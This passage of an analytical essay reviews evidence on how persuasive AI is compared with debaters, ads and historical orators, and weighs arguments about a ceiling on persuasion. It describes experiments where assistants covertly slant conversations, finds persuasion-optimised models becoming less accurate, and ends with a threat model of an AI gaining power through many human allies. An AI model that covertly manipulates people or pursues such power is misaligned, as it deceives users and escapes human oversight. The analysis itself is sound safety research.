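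Confident wording seems to have helped, and it is the closest thing in these contests to a style in the ordinary sense. But it can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek used confident words more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

### Formal debates and written messages

A formal debate gives both sides the same number of turns, and the audience judges who won. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

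With only 100 debates, the model's true win rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the ranking is even less certain if each human debated only about five times. The scores for particular qualities are more informative. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. So this older model was about as good as a strong debater overall, but not the best at everything. Raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether human or AI.

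AI has no speed advantage when each side writes a single message, because a human expert can spend hours on it. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* describes an experiment with 4,955 people in which messages by GPT-4 rivalled those of professional persuaders and beat them on some issues. GPT-4 is an old model, so the near-tie doesn't rule out a win for today's AI at this length. The near-tie is consistent with the result for the restricted AI, which also lost its lead when it had to be brief.

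### Campaign advertisements

Political chatbots usually compete with advertisements rather than debaters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Other people watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The researchers picked this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier work. Both the chatbot and the video raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, a little over half of the effect on a scale of support for immigrants remained, again with no clear difference between chatbot and video.

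The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real advertisements, 30 to 60 seconds long, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The two did equally well at increasing the share of people who agreed with the message, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

These chatbots had very different instructions from the ones that beat the debaters. Chen and colleagues told them to listen, acknowledge feelings, build rapport by showing vulnerability, answer objections and adapt to the other person. This mixture of styles was based on what works for human canvassers. A typical chatbot wrote only 258 to 281 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the later AI wrote in a single reply. With a mixture of warm styles at human length, the chatbots did about as well as a short film, while the later AI beat champion debaters using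 one plain style at several times the length. The chatbots also ran on older models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to length alone.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that newer models now outperform standard campaign advertisements, some by more than others.

Campaigns also have to get people to listen. When Chen and colleagues included that cost, they estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people much more easily than it can get them to talk to a chatbot.

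## Presence, fame and acquaintance

The debaters and canvassers who lost to AI typed anonymously, without the voices, reputations and trusted relationships that helped people like Clinton and Jobs. Studies of famous leaders and speakers give some idea of how much these advantages matter.

### Hitler's speeches

After Adolf Hitler left prison in 1924, many German state governments thought his speeches so dangerous that they banned him from speaking in public. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before at least 4.5 million people, and the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

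Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches caused this rise. They compared where and when Hitler spoke with election results in about 1,000 counties and cities. Because Hitler favoured populous areas and, once he began to travel by plane, places near an airfield, the researchers matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, judging by its size, its earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party and several other factors. They also left out counties just outside the visited areas because their residents might have travelled to hear him.

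They then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose Nazi support rose from 12% to 25% of eligible voters in a visited county, and from 10% to 22% in its match. The increases are 13 and 12 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the visit is 1 point. Subtracting one increase from the other removes lasting differences between the two counties from the estimate, along with anything that raised the Nazi vote equally in both, such as a national rise in unemployment. The method works only if the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the visit.

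Most of the estimated effects on the Nazi vote were within 1 percentage point of zero, and few were distinguishable from zero. The estimate was negative for 1930 to July 1932, when the party made its largest gains. Counties that Hitler visited three or more times showed no clearer effect than those he visited once, and crowd size made no consistent difference.

The largest effect in any of the elections was on turnout, which Hitler's appearances reduced by 2.4 points in 1930, mostly at the expense of the communists. Selb and Munzert connect this with Nazi violence against opponents around these events. Frightening people away from the polls is a kind of influence, but it has little to do with oratory.

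Hitler's speeches did seem to win votes in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg, who hardly campaigned, had limited the campaign to six days by decree. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances around the country. He gained more than two million votes between the first and second rounds, and Selb and Munzert attribute some of them to these appearances, though the effect was far too small to win him the election. A short, intense and almost unopposed campaign just before the vote probably gives a speaker the best chance of showing an effect.

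The method can detect only effects that were stronger near the speech than elsewhere. If Hitler inspired party members who then canvassed the whole region, or if newspapers spread his words across the country, support would have risen in the unvisited counties too, and the comparison would miss the effect. Selb and Munzert think any national spread was limited, because most of the media were hostile and the Nazis' own national newspaper had a small circulation. But they accept that the speeches may have raised money, recruited members or made the party look energetic. They also had no data on who attended, and if the crowds were mostly supporters, there were few new votes to win among them.

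The study therefore measures how much a visit added to a campaign already under way, which may be much less than Hitler's total contribution to his party. Even so, such a famous orator had surprisingly little measurable effect on the places where he spoke.

Selb and Munzert also describe research by Adena and colleagues, which found that before the Nazis took power, when German radio was mostly pro-government, areas with better reception supported the Nazis less. Soon after the Nazis took control of the mass media, those areas supported them more. The party's speakers can hardly have become so much more skilful that quickly, so control of the radio is the likelier explanation.

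### A radio priest and a founding president

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, had almost 30 million weekly radio listeners in the 1930s. He blamed the Depression on bankers and communists, turned against President Roosevelt, and later broadcast antisemitic propaganda. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how well each county could receive the programme and compared similar counties whose signals happened to be stronger or weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by roughly 2.4 percentage points.

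In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, which is roughly the share of listeners who voted against Roosevelt because of the broadcasts. Fox News had a rate of about 11% in an earlier study, and estimates for other news media typically range from 6% to 20%.

Coughlin's large effect is compatible with Hitler's small one. Coughlin spoke to the same people week after week, and Wang compares places that could hear him well with places that could hardly hear him. Selb and Munzert mostly compare places that got one more speech with places that didn't, in a country where everyone already knew who Hitler was.

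It is harder to tell how much of Coughlin's effect came from skill. Wang credits his extraordinary voice, but also his authority as a priest, the simple remedies he offered to people desperate for an explanation of the Depression, and the airtime he bought on a network of stations. The effect was larger among Catholics, as we would expect if being a priest helped, and smaller in counties where more people could read. What he said also mattered. Cities with more exposure to Coughlin were more likely to form a branch of a pro-Nazi organisation, but only after he had become more antisemitic.

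Coughlin needed other people's cooperation to reach his audience. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters moved to end his programme. His voice was then of little use to him, though his past broadcasts still affected opinion.

*Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2023) tracks the influence of a leader's visits over a longer period. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, visited more than 167 cities between 1923 and 1938 to promote his reforms, one of which replaced words of Arabic and Persian origin with "Pure Turkish" ones. Turkish first names are ordinary nouns, so Assouad could use birth records to count the parents who chose names in the new language. She compared districts where Atatürk stopped on his way elsewhere with nearby districts he passed through without stopping.

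Atatürk's visits raised the use of Pure Turkish names by 7%. The effect grew to more than 20% after fifteen years and disappeared after twenty-five. A stirring speech would probably have had its largest effect at once, so the slow growth suggests that something else was responsible. The effect was stronger where Atatürk met the local elite than where he held mass rallies. His visits also led to the opening of People's Houses, community centres run by his party, which spread the new names further, mainly in places he had visited.

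Atatürk seems to have persuaded a fairly small number of influential people, who then built institutions that influenced everyone else, though not always by persuasion. Assouad points out that parents may have chosen one of the new names out of conviction, to help their child's career or out of fear. Kurdish areas adopted the names more in the short run, which suggests that fear played a part.

This route to influence is more like Agent-5's in *AI 2027* than a rally speaker's. An AI that won over a few officials could have a large effect through their institutions even if it was only moderately persuasive with the public.

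### Charisma credited after success

Famous careers also mislead us because people tend to see charisma in those who have already succeeded. For *Does CEO charisma matter?* (2006), Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues collected 770 surveys from senior managers about the chief executives of 128 large American companies. When a company had performed well, managers later rated its chief executive as more charismatic. But companies with more charismatic chief executives did not go on to perform better.

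*CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance*, by Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues, studied large companies over ten years and likewise found no link between chief executives' charisma ratings and any measure of the firm's performance. Charismatic chief executives earned more, and their companies' shares did better when conditions were very uncertain. These executives may have been good at persuading boards and investors, or their large salaries may have made them look more impressive to the colleagues who rated them.

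Death can make someone seem more charismatic. In *Dying for Charisma*, Steffens, Peters and colleagues had 392 Americans read a short biography of a scientist who had worked on a vaccine. The two versions were identical except that one said he had died. Readers of that version rated his charisma at 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.93 for the others, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. *Attributions of leaders' charisma increase after their death* (van Dick, Fink and colleagues, 2019) replicated the finding.

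Steffens and colleagues also examined news about 48 heads of state who had died in office. References to charisma became more common overall after the leaders' deaths, but less common for 13 of them. The University of Queensland (2016) reports that such references became almost four times as frequent for Pope John Paul II. Obituaries discuss personality more than ordinary political news does, so the experiment with the scientist is better evidence.

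Bismarck and Jobs were successful and are now dead, so both effects have improved their reputations. LSE's *When do charismatic leaders rise to the top job* gives Jobs as an example of how hard it is to tell whether a leader's reputation comes from charisma or results, since he seemed charismatic and his company did very well. Charisma is more than a label for success, because changing the charismatic signals in a speech can change how hard listeners work. But we can't tell from someone's career that they were 6 standard deviations above average in skill.

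If hindsight inflates these reputations, an AI would need less skill to match the people on Alexander's list than their legends suggest. It would also gain less from matching them, because part of what we attribute to their skill had other causes.

### Voice, video and avatars

In earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues discuss, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding high-quality listening brought no gain. If this holds for AI, text contests only slightly understate how persuasive charming speakers are. But a short video differs from a live conversation, and someone who loses a typed exchange to an AI might do better in person.

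A person's voice may affect how charismatic they seem more than it affects what they achieve. In *Perception of charisma in text and speech*, 149 people read or listened to speeches about Brexit by four British politicians and rated each speaker's charisma. The emotions in a speech affected the ratings differently when people heard it than when they read it. Someone who writes charismatically may therefore need a different style for speaking.

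AI can already hold a conversation by phone. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents called 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but some had male voices and others female. The voice made no overall difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with stereotypes about women, while male voices had no such disadvantage. A human caller can't do much about this, whereas an AI could pick whichever voice suits the topic, which would be a simple kind of switching.

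The experiment didn't compare phone calls with text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes both, and AI was more persuasive than control conversations in each. But only 24 people took part by audio, too few to tell whether speaking helped, and they could also see a transcript.

Giving an AI an on-screen body might also help it persuade people. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of how AI avatars affect environmental attitudes and behaviour, cites evidence that human-like features can make people more likely to comply because they feel that someone is present. People can comply without agreeing, but compliance may be enough for a persuader who wants a donation.

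### Friends, strangers and machines

Hackenburg and colleagues also note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Even an inarticulate friend has advantages over a skilled stranger, because we know how the friend's past advice turned out, usually open their messages, and risk harming the friendship if we ignore them. An AI could use these advantages by drafting messages, but only if people were willing to send them to their friends.

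Being a machine can sometimes help. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to the opposing side when they believed a message came from AI. They were also more willing to share counterarguments and look for more of them, and felt less hostile towards the other side. Perhaps people feel less need to defend themselves when no human opponent is trying to win. Openness is only a first step towards agreement, but hostile human campaigners often fail to achieve it.

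Outside an experiment, people can also refuse to talk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change among people who have no choice about seeing the message, and doesn't measure whether people think it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through AI. A campaign whose chatbots annoyed voters could lose more support than the conversations gained.

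### Eight weeks of hints

A chatbot that people use every day could build trust over months and slip its arguments into ordinary conversations. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of this so far, and the covert approach did badly.

The researchers treated one question, about support for a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the familiar assistant moved the result by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. One openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot moved it by 21 points.

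On the full scale of attitudes, the gap was about tenfold (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034), and the published figures allow a rough breakdown of it:

- About half of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people it did reach, the estimated effect was twice as large, at 0.068.
- The effect seems to have faded quickly. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14, about double again.
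- That leaves the open conversation ahead by a factor of about 2.6. It was also a much larger dose. The chatbot wrote a typical 212 words in it, while the sentences about basic income in a covert conversation came to only 54.

The second step is the least certain, because people's own behaviour during the experiment determined who had a recent opening. Those who had one may have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily they were persuaded.

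Repeating the brief remarks didn't make them more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect. However, even the top third heard only about two brief remarks in eight weeks, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that returned to a subject every day.

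Familiarity had at most a modest benefit. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the month before the experiment. The assistant moved participants who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot that moved people most was the one they had never used.

A familiar assistant can be more persuasive when the conversation is already about the subject. During the first month, Velez and colleagues had paid participants to discuss social media with it. For some, the assistant presented social media favourably, while for others it gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can shift attitudes, but someone has to bring up the subject. Even economic problems came up in only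 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

An assistant that pushes harder risks losing the relationship, as does a human friend who keeps steering the conversation towards politics. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to continue using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case.

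The experiment could understate what a determined company might achieve, because the researchers didn't train the models to persuade, participants had known the assistant for only a month when the hints began, and they knew they were in a study. It could also overstate it, because people were paid to talk to the assistant at least ten times a week and few Americans have firm views on the subject.

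### Getting assets without being human

An AI could acquire some of these assets, imitate others and borrow most of the rest from people.

| Asset | Could an AI acquire it? | Could it imitate it? | Could it borrow it from a human ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and face | Yes, synthetic ones | Yes, including those of a real person | Yes, if someone speaks its words |
| Office and power | Only if people hand over authority | Briefly, by pretending to hold an office | Yes, by advising an official |
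| Fame and devoted followers | Perhaps, over time | Yes, by impersonation, until someone exposes it | Yes, through an endorsement |
| A record of good results | Yes, by giving good advice | With false claims, which people may check | Partly, if a trusted expert vouches for it |
| An organisation | Partly, by running many copies of itself | Yes, with fake supporters online | Yes, through a party, company or charity |
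| Access to an audience | Yes, if many people use it | No, since the audience has to be real | Yes, through a broadcaster or platform |
| Friendship | Perhaps, through long use | Yes, at least by text | Yes, by drafting messages between friends |
| Membership of a group | Doubtful | Yes, by posing as a member | Yes, through a spokesperson |

Group membership may matter more than it appears to. Steffens and colleagues review evidence that people see leaders as more charismatic when those leaders are typical of the group they lead. A farmer may listen to another farmer on land taxes and ignore an AI with better arguments. The AI could pretend to be a farmer online, but it would do better to find a real farmer who agreed with it, because that person would also be convincing at a public meeting.

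Nobody can acquire good timing in the same way. Coughlin became a political broadcaster during the worst depression in American history, and without it he might have remained an obscure priest. But an AI could prepare arguments for many situations and wait for one of them to arise. Waiting is easier for a system that doesn't age or need to earn a living.

An AI that wants to borrow an official's authority or a celebrity's fans must first persuade that person or offer something in return. It also depends on them afterwards, and the official may lose an election, the celebrity may change their mind, and either may reveal that the words came from an AI. But an AI that needs only a few allies can choose the people most open to its case and approach thousands of them at once.

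## Arguments about the ceiling on AI persuasion

AI already persuades strangers by text better than the average champion debater. That could be close to the limit for any persuader, or far below it. Nobody can test a persuader that doesn't exist yet, so arguments about the ceiling rely mostly on analogies and on trends in current models.

### Sprinters and bell curves

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander thinks it would be "a crazy coincidence" if the limit on charisma were at Clinton's level. He compares charisma to running. If nature limited running to 15 miles an hour, many athletic people would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. But Usain Bolt does stand out, and Alexander estimates that the physical limit on speed is about ten million times Bolt's best. Clinton stands out for charisma in the same way.

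The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. On a bell curve, these three people would be about 2.3, 4.75 and 6.3 standard deviations above average. Another eight billion people would raise the record by only about 0.1 standard deviations. If this picture is right, nobody has met a persuader 8 standard deviations above average because too few people have ever lived, and population size wouldn't limit a designed system in the same way.

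But most charisma scores come from questionnaires that add up many answers, whereas running speed can be measured directly with a stopwatch. Sums of many loosely related answers tend to form a bell curve whatever they measure, so the curve is weak evidence of how much charismatic people sway their listeners.

Even if persuasive skill follows a bell curve, its effect on listeners may level off as skill increases. Suppose an average persuader moves people by 8 percentage points. Each standard deviation of skill above average might add 2 points, or the effect might approach a maximum of 16 points, following the formula 16 / (1 + e^(−z/2)), where z is skill in standard deviations above average.

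| Skill (standard deviations) | Effect with no ceiling (pp) | Effect with a ceiling of 16 (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| +2 | 12 | 11.7 |
| +4 | 16 | 14.1 |
| +6 | 20 | 15.2 |
| +12 | 32 | 16.0 |

For the roughly 95% of persuaders within two standard deviations of the average, the two columns never differ by more than about 0.3 points. The bunching that Alexander looks for would appear only above about four standard deviations over the average, a level that roughly one person in 32,000 reaches. The tournament for online workers started with 1,154 people, so probably none of them were that skilled. The AI's effect of about 13.9 points in the expert contests also fits either column.

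Flattening also makes it less of a coincidence that Clinton would be near the ceiling. If the effect levels off somewhere around +4, everyone beyond that point is near the ceiling, including Clinton and any superintelligence, so the ceiling doesn't have to be exactly at Clinton's level.

Sprinting may also be a poor comparison because a running track doesn't react to the runner. Engineers built machines faster than Bolt by replacing legs with wheels, but a persuasive AI still has to persuade a human listener. If some of the limit comes from the listener, a better persuader can't remove that part.

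The AI Futures Project replies that there may well be a limit, but that we have no reason to put it at the human level. Human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where people didn't need to forecast as well as possible. This reply is weaker for persuasion than for forecasting. People who could win allies and partners by talking presumably had more children, so evolution may have improved persuasion much more than, say, mathematics. But it would also have favoured listeners who were hard to fool, and neither persuasion nor resistance to it need have reached a natural limit. Evolution also didn't prepare people for an AI that can write 294 words in a second.

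The expert contests support Alexander on a narrower point. The debaters were held back partly by how fast they could think and type, which is a limit of the persuader. An AI without that limit did better with the same kind of listener. The ceiling for a typed conversation is therefore higher than what coached champions achieved on average, though nobody knows by how much.

### Acting against one's own interest

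In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". AI Futures Project quotes the essay at length to dispute it.

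This prediction is narrower than a prediction that AI won't be superpersuasive. It doesn't cover changing someone's opinion of the monarchy, or getting people to do something that is good for them. An AI that was more persuasive than untrained people wouldn't refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. They think humans are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion. The idea suits forecasting well, since even the best forecaster can't expect to call a fair coin correctly more than 50% of the time.

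It suits persuasion less well, because randomness in how people react doesn't limit the average reaction. Suppose chance makes one listener move 15 points more than expected and another 15 points less. The persuader's average effect on the two could still be 5 points, or 25. Randomness does make it hard to learn which message works best, and experienced campaigners are poor at predicting this, but an AI with far more data might overcome that obstacle.

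Several of the experiments described earlier test part of the prediction.

| Experiment | Trained human rivals? | Did people act? | Against their own interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policies | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Donations to Save the Children | Yes | Yes | They gave up money, but perhaps for a cause they valued |
| Quiz with money at stake | No, online workers | Yes, by choosing answers | Yes, when they followed bad advice |
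| Petitions | No human rivals | Yes | No |

The donation experiment comes closest to showing that AI can persuade people to knowingly act against their self-interest, since AI was better than trained fundraisers at getting people to donate. Whether donating counts depends on what self-interest means. Someone who gives 50p to a children's charity is poorer but may be glad to have given it. In the quiz, people who followed Claude's misleading advice lost money, but they didn't know the advice was bad for them.

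Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI got people to buy things and to believe conspiracy theories. Being able to do these things doesn't mean AI does them better than a trained person.

None of these experiments used teams of humans with tools. The natural human comparison for getting people to act against their interests is a professional fraud gang with scripts and lists of victims. Researchers can't hire one. But they could give people £5, have persuaders try to talk them into swapping it for a lottery ticket worth £3 on average, and then refund any losses.

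The results so far therefore weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. If trained humans were near a general limit on persuasion, AI shouldn't have beaten them so clearly at changing opinions and raising donations. But people may guard their own interests much more carefully than their views on pensions, and an AI's advantage could disappear when those interests are at stake.

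The AI Futures Project replies by citing the history of forecasting. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and methods of combining forecasts later did better still. However, a ceiling can exist even if every record is eventually broken. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, performance can keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit.

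Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their account to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and say they don't know what comes after it. Alexander's superintelligence might belong to that later period, in which case the two sides disagree more about what will happen than about what is possible.

### Limits in the audience

In discussing the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of communication put a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, for example, argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. In his view, humans evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, and to consider whether to trust the speaker.

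Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims in the expert contests were about as strongly associated with persuasion, and with a feeling of having learned a lot, as accurate claims were. If people checked claims well, the false ones should have persuaded them less. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up also had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

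This counts against the idea that vigilance filters out false claims, at least over 14 minutes with no reason to look anything up. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people are wary of speakers. In ordinary life people often know who is talking to them and who would benefit if they changed their minds, but the persuadees knew neither, so they had little to be wary of.

Existing beliefs didn't stop people from changing their minds either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from the Levers data that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points among all participants and by 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. This doesn't necessarily mean opponents are easier to persuade, because they have more room to move up the scale. But few people have built their lives around a position on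 the state pension age, and existing beliefs might be a much greater obstacle for an AI that tried to change someone's religion.

Persuasion fades with time, which is a greater problem for persuaders. Among people who answered the follow-up survey to the three opinion experiments, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

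If such a conversation shifts a person's opinion by an average of 1.9 points ten months later, a campaign would have to hold one with just over half of a country's population to shift its average opinion by 1 point. Talking to people repeatedly might work better, but nobody has tested whether the lasting effects of several long conversations add up.

The persuasive effect that remains after ten months may be fairly durable. In the Levers experiments, GPT-4o kept about 40% of its effect after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but AI kept about 14% in the expert contests. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, but fading probably slows after the first few weeks.

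Rival persuaders also limit each other, so in a contest such as a referendum, a side's lead over its opponent matters more than the size of its own effect. If both sides have equally good AI, much of their effort may cancel out, however high the ceiling is. If one side has AI and the other has only champion debaters, the experiments suggest that the side with AI would have an advantage of about 5 points per conversation, at least at first.

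Attention may be scarcer than willingness to change one's mind. A chatbot that moves people by 14 points but reaches 1% of voters shifts average opinion by 0.14 points, while an advertisement that moves people by half a point but reaches 60% of voters shifts it by 0.3 points. The chatbot would still have less effect if it were twice as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note more generally that a message's reach tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. They add that online platforms may increasingly require proof that an account belongs to a human, which would keep persuasive AIs away from many people.

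Labelling AI-written messages is a less promising barrier to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive.

The best reply to the argument from attention is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an AI doesn't have to win their attention first. But they mostly talk about other things, and the familiar assistants that tried to slip in arguments about basic income had few chances to do so. Scarce attention also mainly limits mass persuasion. An AI trying to influence a minister might need only that minister's attention, and the minister could already be using it to draft speeches.

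### Learning to persuade from slow feedback

Some sceptics argue that AI will become superhuman at subjects with checkable answers long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. A model can practise mathematics on vast numbers of problems and quickly find out which answers are right, but to practise persuasion it needs people to talk to, and their reactions are a noisy measure of how well it did. If chance variation between conversations has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as before, estimating the difference between two approaches to within 1 point takes about 1,700 conversations using each.

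Money is less of an obstacle than this suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, paying people to hold that many conversations would cost about £100,000, a small sum for a large AI company. A typical canvasser in the expert contests had held less than a fifth as many conversations in their career.

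When this predictor chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, two open models (models anyone can download and modify) became 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that leading companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points, from a baseline of 9.8.

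Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. A conversation may succeed because the listener was open-minded, and a model that imitates it would then learn little about persuasion.

The leading models may have gained little because they were already near a ceiling, or because the predictor could only choose among replies that a model had already written. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models' replies may have been too similar to give it much choice. Training that rewarded a model for changing minds, and let it discover new ways of doing so, might achieve more. It could also teach the model to say whatever persuades people, even if it is false. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness made the open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate.

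Persuasive ability can also improve as a by-product of other training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be about the same size. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders don't know which change caused the gain. The gain still weakens the argument that persuasion will lag because companies can't train for it directly.

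Companies that run chatbots have another source of feedback. The AI Futures Project says that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful from them. Nobody measures users' opinions before and after most of these conversations, so the signal is much weaker than in an experiment. But some users say that an argument has convinced them, and even a tiny share of hundreds of millions of conversations would provide many examples.

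Making models larger might also make them more persuasive. In the Levers experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect (margin of error 1.07 to 2.13). If that trend continued, doubling the baseline of 10.6 points for leading models would take nearly seven tenfold increases, or about five million times as much computing power.

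That figure is a poor forecast because it depends on a trend that may not hold for the most advanced models. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. The true gain for these models could therefore be zero or match the overall trend. The sizes of several leading models are also outsiders' estimates. A superintelligence would presumably differ from GPT-4.5 in more than size, just as the two versions of GPT-4o differed in something other than size.

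The benefits of model size level off sooner for single written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, adds that size made no clear difference after adjusting for whether a message was coherent and on topic. The best models already met both criteria perfectly.

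A ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be needn't apply to conversations, where a persuader can use more skills, such as answering objections. In the Levers experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

Still, the persuasive effect of conversations may be flattening too. In the Levers experiments, GPT-4.5 moved people's views by 15.5 points when told to rely on facts. In the expert contests, a mostly newer set of models using the same strategy averaged about 13.9. This is far from proof of a ceiling, because the policies, people and chat systems differed, and the 13.9 averages stronger and weaker models. But if persuasive effects were rising as quickly as AI's scores in mathematics, the average would probably have been higher.

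### Whether a small edge would be enough

The ceiling may hardly matter, since Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon each took control of a state with only human abilities. An AI slightly better than they were at winning support might do the same through human allies. It could back hundreds of ambitious people at once, drop the ones who failed, and wait for a war or a depression to give the others a chance to take power. Its first allies might be the leaders of the company that built it, who would be inclined to think well of their own creation.

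This argument depends more on the number of attempts than on persuasive skill. Suppose each of 200 allies has an independent 1% chance of gaining serious power. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 87%. If better advice and speeches raised each ally's chance to 1.5%, the overall chance would rise only to 95%. Most of the danger would come from making 200 attempts, which no human adviser could do.

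The risk of getting caught accumulates in the same way. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of exposing the whole scheme, the AI has only about an even chance of succeeding before someone exposes it. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because one suspicious journalist could put everyone on guard.

Critics of the argument also say that societies react to attempts to exploit them. A software flaw stays open until someone fixes it, but people notice when a stranger is gaining power, and rivals form alliances to stop them. Easy opportunities to gain power therefore seldom last, much as in an efficient market. The reply is that these defenses have failed before, usually in a crisis, and that rapid changes caused by AI, such as mass unemployment, could themselves produce one.

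Another objection is that we remember the few who succeeded. Many revolutionaries as determined as Lenin died in exile. Even those who took power depended on generals, officials and a public who limited what they could do. An AI could reduce its reliance on luck by supporting many allies at once, but it would still depend on people. If it ruled through a dictator, for example, it would have to keep persuading the dictator.

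It is also unclear what an AI could do with power if it still needed humans to run power stations and build computers. One reply is that it could use its influence to get robots built until it no longer needed people. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander similarly suggests that an AI could use persuasion to win support for its automation plans. He thinks this would speed up the AI 2027 scenario, but that the scenario would change little if superpersuasion turned out to be impossible.

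AI also already has some access to people with power. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. An official who regularly asks an AI for advice already gives it attention that a campaign would have to pay for.

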